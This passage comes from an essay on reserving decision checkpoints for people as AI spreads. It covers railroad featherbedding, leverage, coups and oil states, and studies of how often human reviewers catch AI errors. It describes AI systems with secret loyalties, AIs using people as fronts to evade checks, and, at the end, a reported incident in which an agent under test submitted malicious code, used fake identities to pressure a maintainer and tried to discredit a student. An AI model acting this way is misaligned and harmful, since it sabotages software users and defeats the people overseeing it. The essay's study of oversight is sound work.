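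Demirer and colleagues infer from this pattern an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. If that figure applied to the reserved 1 percent of tasks, the loss at a machine output of 10 would be 55 percent instead of 8 percent. But they attribute the gap to human work in the later stages, and some developers may have had few more products worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users are slow to find them, and faster code review would not help in either case.

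### Rules that keep workers without adding a check

A rule can also require people whose presence makes little difference to the result. The best-known example is the fireman on American diesel locomotives. Firemen originally loaded fuel into the engine. Diesel engines made that work unnecessary, but the firemen's union won the National Diesel Agreement of 1937, which kept a fireman on practically every diesel locomotive. A US appeals court recounted this history in *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co.* (1967) and reported the railroads' view that the firemen were no longer needed.

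Time's *Railroads* reports that by 1962 the railroads claimed such "featherbedding", paying workers they did not need, cost them $500 million a year. Congress imposed arbitration the following year, and the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate 90 percent of the firemen's jobs. The railroads removed 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in separation benefits. Firemen with more than ten years of active service could keep their jobs for life.

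The firemen did do some work, however. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), a panel President Kennedy appointed to investigate the dispute, found that the railroads accepted the need for most of what firemen did on freight diesels. Firemen watched the left side of the track, passed signals to the engineer, and found and fixed faults. The railroads argued that the rest of the crew could do all of this. The board proposed judging the jobs by situation and requiring the union to show that removing a fireman would unduly endanger safety or overburden the others.

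The same test applies to any reserved task. If the accounts employee's colleagues, or the software, would catch the same errors without her, the rule only preserves her job. The firemen were less of a burden than a checkpoint would be in one respect, because no train had to wait for a fireman's decision. The railroads paid extra wages but could run as many trains as before.

A similar dispute continues over two-person train crews. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), another US appeals court, explains that a 2024 federal rule requires at least two people on a train unless one would be at least as safe. The court upheld the rule in August by two votes to one. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, objects that no substantial data show that a second person is necessary. The trade publication FreightWaves reports that a study commissioned by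 the railroads' association found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. When the evidence is this thin, the outcome depends largely on who has to prove the case. The present rule puts that burden on the railroads, whereas the board in 1963 would have made the union prove that a job was needed.

### The incentive to drop the check

Competition helped to end the firemen's rule. In 1956, according to the appeals court, the railroads began to hint that they could no longer afford it because they faced competition from other forms of transport. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to face the same pressure. They argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that such limits "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". If they are right, the table at the start of this section also shows how the incentive to evade a rule grows with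 machine output. A country without the 1 percent rule would produce 9 percent more than a country with it when machine output is 10, twice as much when it is 100, and eleven times as much when it is 1,000.

Suppose two banks compete for the same customers, and each can keep or drop a human check on payments. The invented profits below illustrate the incentive, with Bank A's profit listed first.

| | Bank B keeps the check | Bank B drops the check |
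|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps the check** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Bank A drops the check** | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

Bank A and Bank B each earn 4 more by dropping the check, whatever the other does. So both drop it, and undetected fraud drives customers away from both banks. Each earns 8, but would have earned 10 if both had kept the check. Two countries could face the same choice, with national income in place of profit. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar problem in their model of AI verification. A company that uses AI without checking the AI's work keeps the savings, while much of the risk falls on others.

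The banks have a problem only if the check is worth having. If it catches nothing, both might earn 12 by dropping it, and the rule would only cost them money. Anyone who defends a reserved task on these grounds has to show that the people doing it prevent some harm.

The firemen's rule also shows that a stopgap can last. It survived for about 27 years, even as diesel engines replaced almost all others, and removing it took an act of Congress. But the railroads faced a strong union and couldn't move their tracks to another country, while a software company that reviews code by choice has neither constraint. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes reviewed by a person fell by 21 percentage points in about a year.

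### Could liability, insurance, licences or treaties protect the rule?

Catalini and colleagues propose making companies pay for the harm that unchecked AI causes. In the example, each bank would keep the check if dropping it brought expected damages of more than 4. But if courts hold a bank responsible in only one case in ten, the damages in that case must exceed 40, or four times the profit that each bank makes when both keep the check. A bank that cannot pay that much will go bankrupt, so damages beyond what it can pay do little more to deter it.

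Compulsory insurance partly solves this, because the bank pays for the risk in advance. An insurer that charged at least 4 more to cover unchecked payments would make the check worth keeping. The insurer needs a record of past losses to set that price, and new AI systems do not have one. It also faces the risk that one flaw in a widely used system could produce claims from many customers at once.

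Liability and insurance can give a bank a reason to keep people on a check as long as people are the best at it. Once software can prevent the same losses for less money, they favour automation. They also don't protect the leverage employees have from being able to refuse, since nobody can sue a bank because its employees have lost that ability.

Licensing can require a human check directly. If no bank may make payments without one, no bank can gain by openly dropping it. The railroads' experience suggests how such a rule fails. They could not legally escape their union agreements, but their customers could send freight by truck. A bank licence would have to cover payment apps and any other service that customers could use instead. It would also need inspectors who can tell whether a check was actually done or only recorded.

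A national licence does not bind companies in other countries. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on AI will depend on international coordination. Without it, they warn, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. A country with a large market could apply its rule to foreign companies that want to sell there, but they could still operate without the check elsewhere. A treaty could prevent this if each government could verify what the others were doing.

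The design of the reserved task affects how well such a treaty would hold. If people approve rules instead of individual transactions, a country gives up much less output by complying, so it has less to gain by cheating. But cheating would also be harder to detect. A company that makes a million payments a day with only three reviewers is plainly breaking a treaty that requires a person to release every payment, but it may be complying with one that requires people to approve only the rules.

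## Does being needed give people the power to refuse?

Even a rule that survives competition may keep people at a task without giving them any power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have power partly because economies and governments cannot run without them. Leaders therefore have to keep most people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easier to overlook than deliberate influence, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, because no society has ever been without it.

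They apply this to governments by asking what a government needs from its people and how those people can withhold it.

| Who | What the government needs from them | How they can resist | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Money | Earn less, evade taxes, demand a say in return | Profits from AI replace taxes on people's work |
| Officials and judges | Running services and applying the law | Delay, use discretion, refuse | AI drafts, interprets and applies the law |
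| Soldiers and police | Force against those who disobey | Refuse orders, stand aside, overthrow the government | Surveillance and autonomous weapons need few people |

Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, trace public education and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid doing too much harm to the population that supplies soldiers. If AI replaces these workers and soldiers, citizens may still vote, but a government loses much less by ignoring them.

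This can happen without any ruler planning it. AI could make public services cheaper and reduce petty corruption, so each replacement of an official may look like an improvement. If their controls work, AI officials would also not build rival centres of power or object on principle. Sharing out the profits of AI would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would give the state leverage over people who depend on its payments.

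Pensioners are an obvious counterexample, because few of them do paid work and democracies still protect their property and pay their pensions. But pensioners vote in countries where working people staff the courts, the police and the tax office, and most of those workers expect to grow old. Pensioners' security shows that an individual can be safe without being needed, but not whether a whole population could be.

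### Coups and the "intelligence curse"

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on the people a ruler needs to seize power illegally. Somebody has to arrest the ministers, occupy the television station and run the government the next morning, and any of these people can refuse or warn others. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Somebody at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A small group could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

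Their proposed remedies depend only partly on keeping people in their jobs. They want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits that look for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies with access to the most capable systems. People would keep the job of overseeing who controls those systems. An AI that refused illegal orders could replace a soldier's refusal without slowing down lawful operations. But soldiers each decide for themselves, whereas anyone able to retrain a widely used AI system could remove its refusals everywhere at once.

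In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments build schools and companies pay good salaries largely because productive people make them richer, and that AI that does the work instead would remove that incentive. The name comes from the "resource curse", in which some countries rich in oil or minerals end up poor and badly governed.

To keep people in charge, Drago and Laine would ban AI from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards and holding top executive posts. They also want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that governments and companies need people for longer, though they accept that this is temporary. The ban could last longer, but it would reserve work for only a few people, and a director who approves whatever the company's AI recommends would still comply with it.

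### What happened in oil states

A government with large oil revenues depends less on its taxpayers, so oil states offer a partial test of the argument, though the evidence is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and other resources. They compared each country with its own past, because lasting differences between countries could otherwise distort the result. They found no link between greater reliance and authoritarian rule, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

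Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data from 1800 onward and found that the relationship between oil and democratization depended on the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year. With the threshold raised to $500, the difference was fivefold.

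They attribute this to foreign companies keeping most of the profits until governments took control of the oil in the 1970s. If they are right, oil money began to protect dictators once it reached the government, as the leverage argument predicts. They also point out that no country passed the $100 threshold before 1918, so much of the long record covers a period with hardly any oil income.

Haber and Menaldo separately followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected, since most grew more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil made much more progress toward democracy over the same years.

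The reanalysis gives good evidence that oil income has helped dictators since about 1980, but it does not show that the loss of taxpayers' leverage is the reason, because oil money also pays for patronage and police. Six of the eleven long-standing producers that Andersen and Ross follow from 1960 are around the Persian Gulf, so regional politics may explain part of the difference. Ross (2013) reviews the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and calls the evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer "robust", though Ross is a party to the dispute.

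Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, not democracies that collapsed. Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil and remains a democracy. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already strongly democratic did not. A democracy that automates its workforce might therefore do better than the oil dictatorships. But oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them too.

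Drago and Laine also discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships that each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. So people can have leverage over a government that does not need their work if it fears they will revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive advanced AI, because surveillance could expose a revolt early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat it.

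### Soldiers, strikers and Stanislav Petrov

The clearest cases of leverage are those in which people refused. In February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment in Petrograd, who had fired on demonstrators the day before, mutinied instead of going out again. Other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and troops cleared the square, killing many people.

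Both governments needed soldiers, but the Chinese government could find others who would obey. So the number of people who refuse together matters as much as how essential their work is. Successful mutinies are also better known than quiet dismissals, so famous examples probably exaggerate how often refusal works.

Strikes by small groups follow a similar pattern. In May 1974, loyalists in Northern Ireland called a general strike against a new power-sharing government of unionists and nationalists. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, the army could not run the stations without them, and the government fell after two weeks. Paramilitaries also contributed to the strike's success by blocking roads and intimidating people who wanted to work.

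American air traffic controllers had less success in 1981. Nearly 13,000 of them went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept a reduced service going while the government trained replacements, which took years. If software had already been able to do the work, the government could have replaced the strikers almost immediately.

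Stanislav Petrov's case is the best-known example of a person overruling a machine, but it illustrates judgement more than leverage. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when its satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false before ground radar could confirm it. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

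Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning without him, so we can't say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He mattered because the system gave a person time to assess the alarm and his superiors listened, not because he withheld labour that anyone needed. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that it was lucky he was on duty. Another officer with the same authority might have reported the alarm as real.

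### Who enforces a reserved task?

Most of these cases involve natural bottlenecks. The tsar had no machines that could replace the soldiers, and the power stations needed their engineers. Reserved tasks are different because a replacement for the person already exists.

Suppose a president wants to pay a private militia, and by law no payment can go out until a treasury official approves it. If she refuses and no software can do her job, the president has to find another qualified person who will agree. If software can do her job and only the law keeps it switched off, the president needs just one technician to turn it on. The main objection to reserving tasks for the sake of leverage is that the president, whom the law is supposed to stop, runs the government that enforces it.

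Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects human checks to be evaded even without a coup. An AI can use a willing person as a front, so that a human name appears on a decision no human made. Overseers who don't understand what is happening, and who know they may lose their jobs for arguing or causing delays, have good reason to approve.

Economists who study reserved work often take its enforcement for granted. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* discusses a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which society reserves jobs such as judge and priest for people. With enough of these jobs, wages keep rising even when machines could do everything, though society gives up a growing share of output. Reserving jobs could support incomes in this way, but it gives people power over the state only if the state cannot lift the reservation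 when they refuse.

Reserving a task for people by law can still help against a ruler, who would have to break the law openly to replace them with software. The order to do so would alert judges, banks and army officers that something was wrong, and it might take several days to carry out. But a warning is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it, so a single reserved task is a weak defence in an otherwise automated government.

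#### Dividing the power to enforce

One answer is to give several bodies a veto over any change to the reservation. Suppose the president needs five bodies to agree, and each would agree to an illegal request half the time. If they decide independently, all five agree only about 3 percent of the time. If the president appoints all their leaders, they may all agree almost half the time, so five bodies offer little more protection than one.

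Courts, legislatures and auditors therefore need separate appointments and budgets, and access to information the president doesn't control. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues warn against assuming that institutions will keep one another in check. They cite tobacco companies, which used their wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes.

#### Using keys

Engineers can also build the reservation into the payment system. Cryptographers can divide a digital signing key among nine officials so that at least five of them must approve each payment. As long as the cryptography is sound, no software, however capable, can approve a payment without them. Some nuclear launch procedures apply the same idea physically by requiring two officers to turn their keys together.

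Requiring officials to sign payments with a shared key gives a reserved task some of the strength of a natural bottleneck, but only in systems that reject unsigned payments. The president could order the treasury's bank to accept payments without the signature, or build another payment system. Keys work better if the organisations that check the signatures are outside the president's control and would lose money by accepting an unsigned payment. Keys also don't make officials think about what they are signing, and an official who lets an AI assistant use her share of the key to save time has given away her power to refuse.

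#### Spreading the task widely

A third possibility is to spread the task among thousands of people, as conscription does with military force. A president can bribe or threaten nine officials more easily than nine thousand, and nine thousand are more likely to include somebody who will speak out. But large groups find it harder to agree on when to refuse, and each member may fear being the only one who does. If any official can release any payment, the president also needs only one who is willing.

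In 1981, replacing the air traffic controllers was slow because there were many of them and each new one needed training. Copies of software need no training, so spreading a reserved task among many people no longer delays their replacement much. But it still increases the number of people who would have to break the law or ignore others breaking it.

### When a small group can stop everything

People can also use a bottleneck for purposes that most others reject. The strike in Northern Ireland brought down a government that an elected assembly supported, and the power workers' leverage did not depend on whether their cause was good. A reserved task could let officials block lawful policies, demand bribes or protect their own pay. Nottingham is reluctant to give up growth "so that incumbents can collect rents", meaning income earned only because a rule keeps competitors out.

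The number of key holders who must approve determines how serious this danger is. If five of nine must sign, it takes five refusals to stop a payment. If all nine must sign, one person can stop it, for good reasons or bad. Requiring only one signature prevents a single person from blocking a payment, but it also means the president needs only one cooperative official to get a payment approved.

A temporary veto is a compromise that would let a single official hold a payment for thirty days, after which it would go ahead unless a court blocked it. This would limit what a corrupt or stubborn official could extract and give others time to examine the case. But because only a court could block the payment for longer, the veto would stop an illegal order only if the president did not control the judges.

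## How often do human checkers catch a machine's mistakes?

The power to refuse is little use to a checker who doesn't notice a problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, recently measured how often people notice. Its programming agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command that could do damage, so each prompt is a small checkpoint.

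Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving the command did no harm. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) blocked it. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

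The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the testers' decline, but some of it may come from which testers got that far, since people who approve prompts without reading them reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5 percent, compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught, or about 15 percent. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people also tend to miss the commands that the software misses. If so, a person who sees only what the software has passed will catch less than the 13.6 percent of dangerous cases that the testers caught overall.

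### Permission prompts in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 of every 100 commands were safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, but that rate measures something different, because a user may reject a safe plan when she wants something else. A better comparison is with the testers who had already seen 50 prompts. They blocked 5 percent of clearly dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3 percent of all commands that ordinary users reject.

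A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the agent's approval prompts, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer).

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work. The percentages also don't measure how common such harm is in general, since they cover only flagged sessions.

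The testers in the experiment were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than a developer protecting a company's database would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in interrupting users less. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get past the classifier.

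Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes themselves rather than leave them to the classifier. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier let 17 percent through. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. So the experiment is good evidence about people who approve a stream of routine requests, but weak evidence about an engineer checking one important change.

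The accounts employee's job is much more like the stream of routine requests. If one in a thousand of her sixty daily payments is fraudulent, she gets one about every 17 working days. At the testers' average rate, she would stop one about every six months and release six or seven in between.

### Physicians with a failing AI

Professionals may catch more mistakes in work they have studied for years than people do when approving commands, which takes little training. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice that appeared to come from an AI system but was chosen by the researchers. The advice was right for 90 percent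 of the first ten recordings, then 60 percent, 50 percent and finally none.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent to 58 percent in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, so they accepted 42 percent of its answers. Half of the recordings were abnormal, and tossing a coin would have given 50 percent accuracy. Afterwards, only one participant in eight mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5 percent said they had noticed.

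Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and they expect people who have already committed to an answer to be less likely to follow bad advice. In the last block, however, those who judged first got 52 percent correct, while those who saw the AI's advice first got 65 percent. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protects people.

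The participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still hear the difference between healthy and unhealthy hearts. But they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues had told them that the AI was 96 percent accurate, and suggest that this led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

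Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for human oversight. A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was right 90 percent of the time, participants working with it scored 81 percent, so they missed the first standard. They missed the second after the AI's accuracy fell.

The trial exaggerates how fast a medical system is likely to fail, and a real doctor would also have the patient's history and symptoms. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch may have confused people as well as warned them, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the bad advice in that block. But accuracy was already below the participants' unassisted level in the second and third blocks, where the pictures matched.

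### Why people miss the errors

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two problems a checker can have. She may be unable to tell good cases from bad ones, or she may tell them apart but demand too much evidence before she objects. Suppose the accounts employee reviews 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The table shows her results with two thresholds for objecting.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
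|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments she blocks | 84% | 50% |
| Good payments she blocks by mistake | 16% | 2% |
| All decisions that are correct | 84% | 97% |

Her ability to recognise fraud is the same in both columns. The theory measures it as

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

and measures the threshold as

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of fraudulent payments she blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good payments she blocks. Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1, 16 percent becomes −1 and 2 percent becomes about −2. d′ is 2 in both columns, but c rises from 0 to 1.

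With the high threshold, she makes far fewer mistakes in total but misses half the frauds. The low threshold stops 34 more frauds but causes about 1,350 more needless delays, or roughly 40 for each extra fraud stopped. If a fraud costs the company more than 40 delays do, she should object more readily, even though a manager who counted her mistakes would think she was getting worse.

#### Rare errors

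People tend to raise their threshold for reporting an object when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed the object 7 percent of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30 percent of the time when only one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced the difference mainly to a higher threshold rather than a reduced ability to see the object.

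Those searches involved no AI, but research on automation supports the same conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people accept more wrong advice from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varies. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. But rarity can't fully explain why people miss mistakes, because the physicians kept following bad advice after it had become common.

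#### The effort of objecting

Objecting to a machine's answer often takes more work than approving it, which usually takes one click. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of that extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports and decided whether the greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each one was right. In one group, anyone who marked a figure as wrong also had to enter the correct one.

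People in that group corrected fewer figures and left more errors in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people are less likely to fix an AI's errors if doing so takes effort. That is true, but the group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was no lower. The extra work made people more reluctant to object to any figure, right or wrong, as in the high-threshold column of the table. That reluctance would still be harmful in a job where missed errors do more harm than false alarms.

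The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 percent of simple copying errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. In this test, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so errors were far more common than in most real work. On average, participants spent no longer on wrong figures than on right ones.

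Participants with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. But each participant judged only ten figures, so the experiment can't show how well people perform after a month of checking.

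#### The pull of a recommendation

A recommendation can also move the threshold directly. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a certain theme. Some people worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, some of whom also got an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

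Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their threshold, c, was lower than that of people working alone, by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those who worked alone. They were the slowest, taking 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who got a bare recommendation.

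The lower threshold was not necessarily worse here, because people working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. But the shift matters in work where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Benk and Miller warn that when forensic analysts use AI to identify suspects, a lower threshold raises the risk of false accusations even if overall accuracy stays high. For the accounts employee, the danger is that a green "safe to pay" label makes her demand more evidence before she objects, though this is an inference, since nobody in the experiment had to approve or block anything.

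Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about word puzzles than other participants did. They were better at recognising themes, but their thresholds were no different. Because they were not professionals, the result is weak evidence about people who check machines' work for a living.

### Where people and machines do well together

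The best evidence in favour of human checking comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists its own assessment. At least one person therefore read every scan.

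Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

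The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The trial does establish that AI did not make the rate much worse.

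MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists and AI can do better together than two radiologists without it. But it did not measure how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, and a doctor and an AI can be very accurate together even if the doctor misses many of the AI's errors. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an AI is right in 95. If the doctor accepts all of the AI's correct answers and catches half of its five errors, together they are right 97.5 percent of the time. In an older experiment on mammograms, which *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites, experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

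#### Experts on their own work

Some researchers argue that the most worrying results come from people who had little reason to care. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine relied on online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or on experts doing something unlike their normal job. The other four all had experts doing realistic tasks from their own field. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

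This is a reasonable objection to applying the results from Anthropic's testers or Beck's online workers directly to professionals. But Ziadeh and Knoche counted studies without combining their effect sizes, and their list of nine includes one study twice. The studies also differed in difficulty and in how accurate the AI was. The heart-sound trial, published after the review, is evidence against the objection, because participants with more experience did no better on a medical task.

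*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, falls in between. The pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and a wrong judgement to a correct one in 29. The AI thus caused slightly more errors than it removed on this yes-or-no question. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the 42 percent of wrong answers that the physicians accepted in the last block of the heart-sound trial.

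Training may help. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of about the same age and education. Each person had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change the answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the cadets' better scores in the practice rounds.

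The researchers think the academy's teaching about AI may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Neither group was good at using advice, though. In about 45 percent of trials, people in both groups kept their own answer when the AI's advice was correct. Some may have been confident in their first answer, so this figure does not measure distrust alone.

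### What separates the good results from the bad?

Being able to do a task is not enough to catch a machine's mistakes in it. The physicians could classify the heart sounds, and most professional testers could presumably recognise a clearly dangerous command if they saw it on its own. The studies differed in how much the design of the work helped people use that ability.

In MASAI, the radiologists were doing their usual work of looking for cancer, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding job that the prompts interrupted. A checker whose main job is the task being checked has a reason to examine each case even if the machine never fails, but someone who is there only to catch the machine's mistakes spends nearly all of her time confirming that nothing is wrong.

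The Swedish AI also sorted the scans by risk. Only about six women in a thousand had a cancer that screening could find, and Wolfe's results suggest that radiologists would miss many cancers when they are that rare. Sorting made cancers much more common among the scans that two people read. Software could sort payments the same way. If the riskiest tenth contained 80 percent of the frauds, fraud would be eight times as common there as among all payments, and the employee would have more reason to stay alert. But fraud would be four to five times rarer among the remaining payments than overall, so she would be even less likely to notice the frauds that the software had misjudged.

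People also need accurate information about how far to trust the machine. In the aircraft study, the researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for advisers described as tested. The cadets and half of the physicians had to judge first, but only the physicians were told that their AI was 96 percent accurate, and nobody corrected that figure as the system deteriorated. The two tasks differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the different results. Still, people who can't learn that a machine's error rate has risen have little reason to trust it less.

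Another approach is to hide the machine's answer. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, a group of radiologists discussed the scan, even if neither reader had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone. The heart-sound participants who judged first also began without the AI's answer, but each then saw it alone and could defer to it without the group discussion that ScreenTrustCAD required.

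#### A case in which people stopped the machine

A second person also helped in the best-known recent case of people catching an AI. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing AI agents when one of them submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to the institute's account, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agent then created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused the code.

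According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw that the code would install malware and warned the maintainer. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him.

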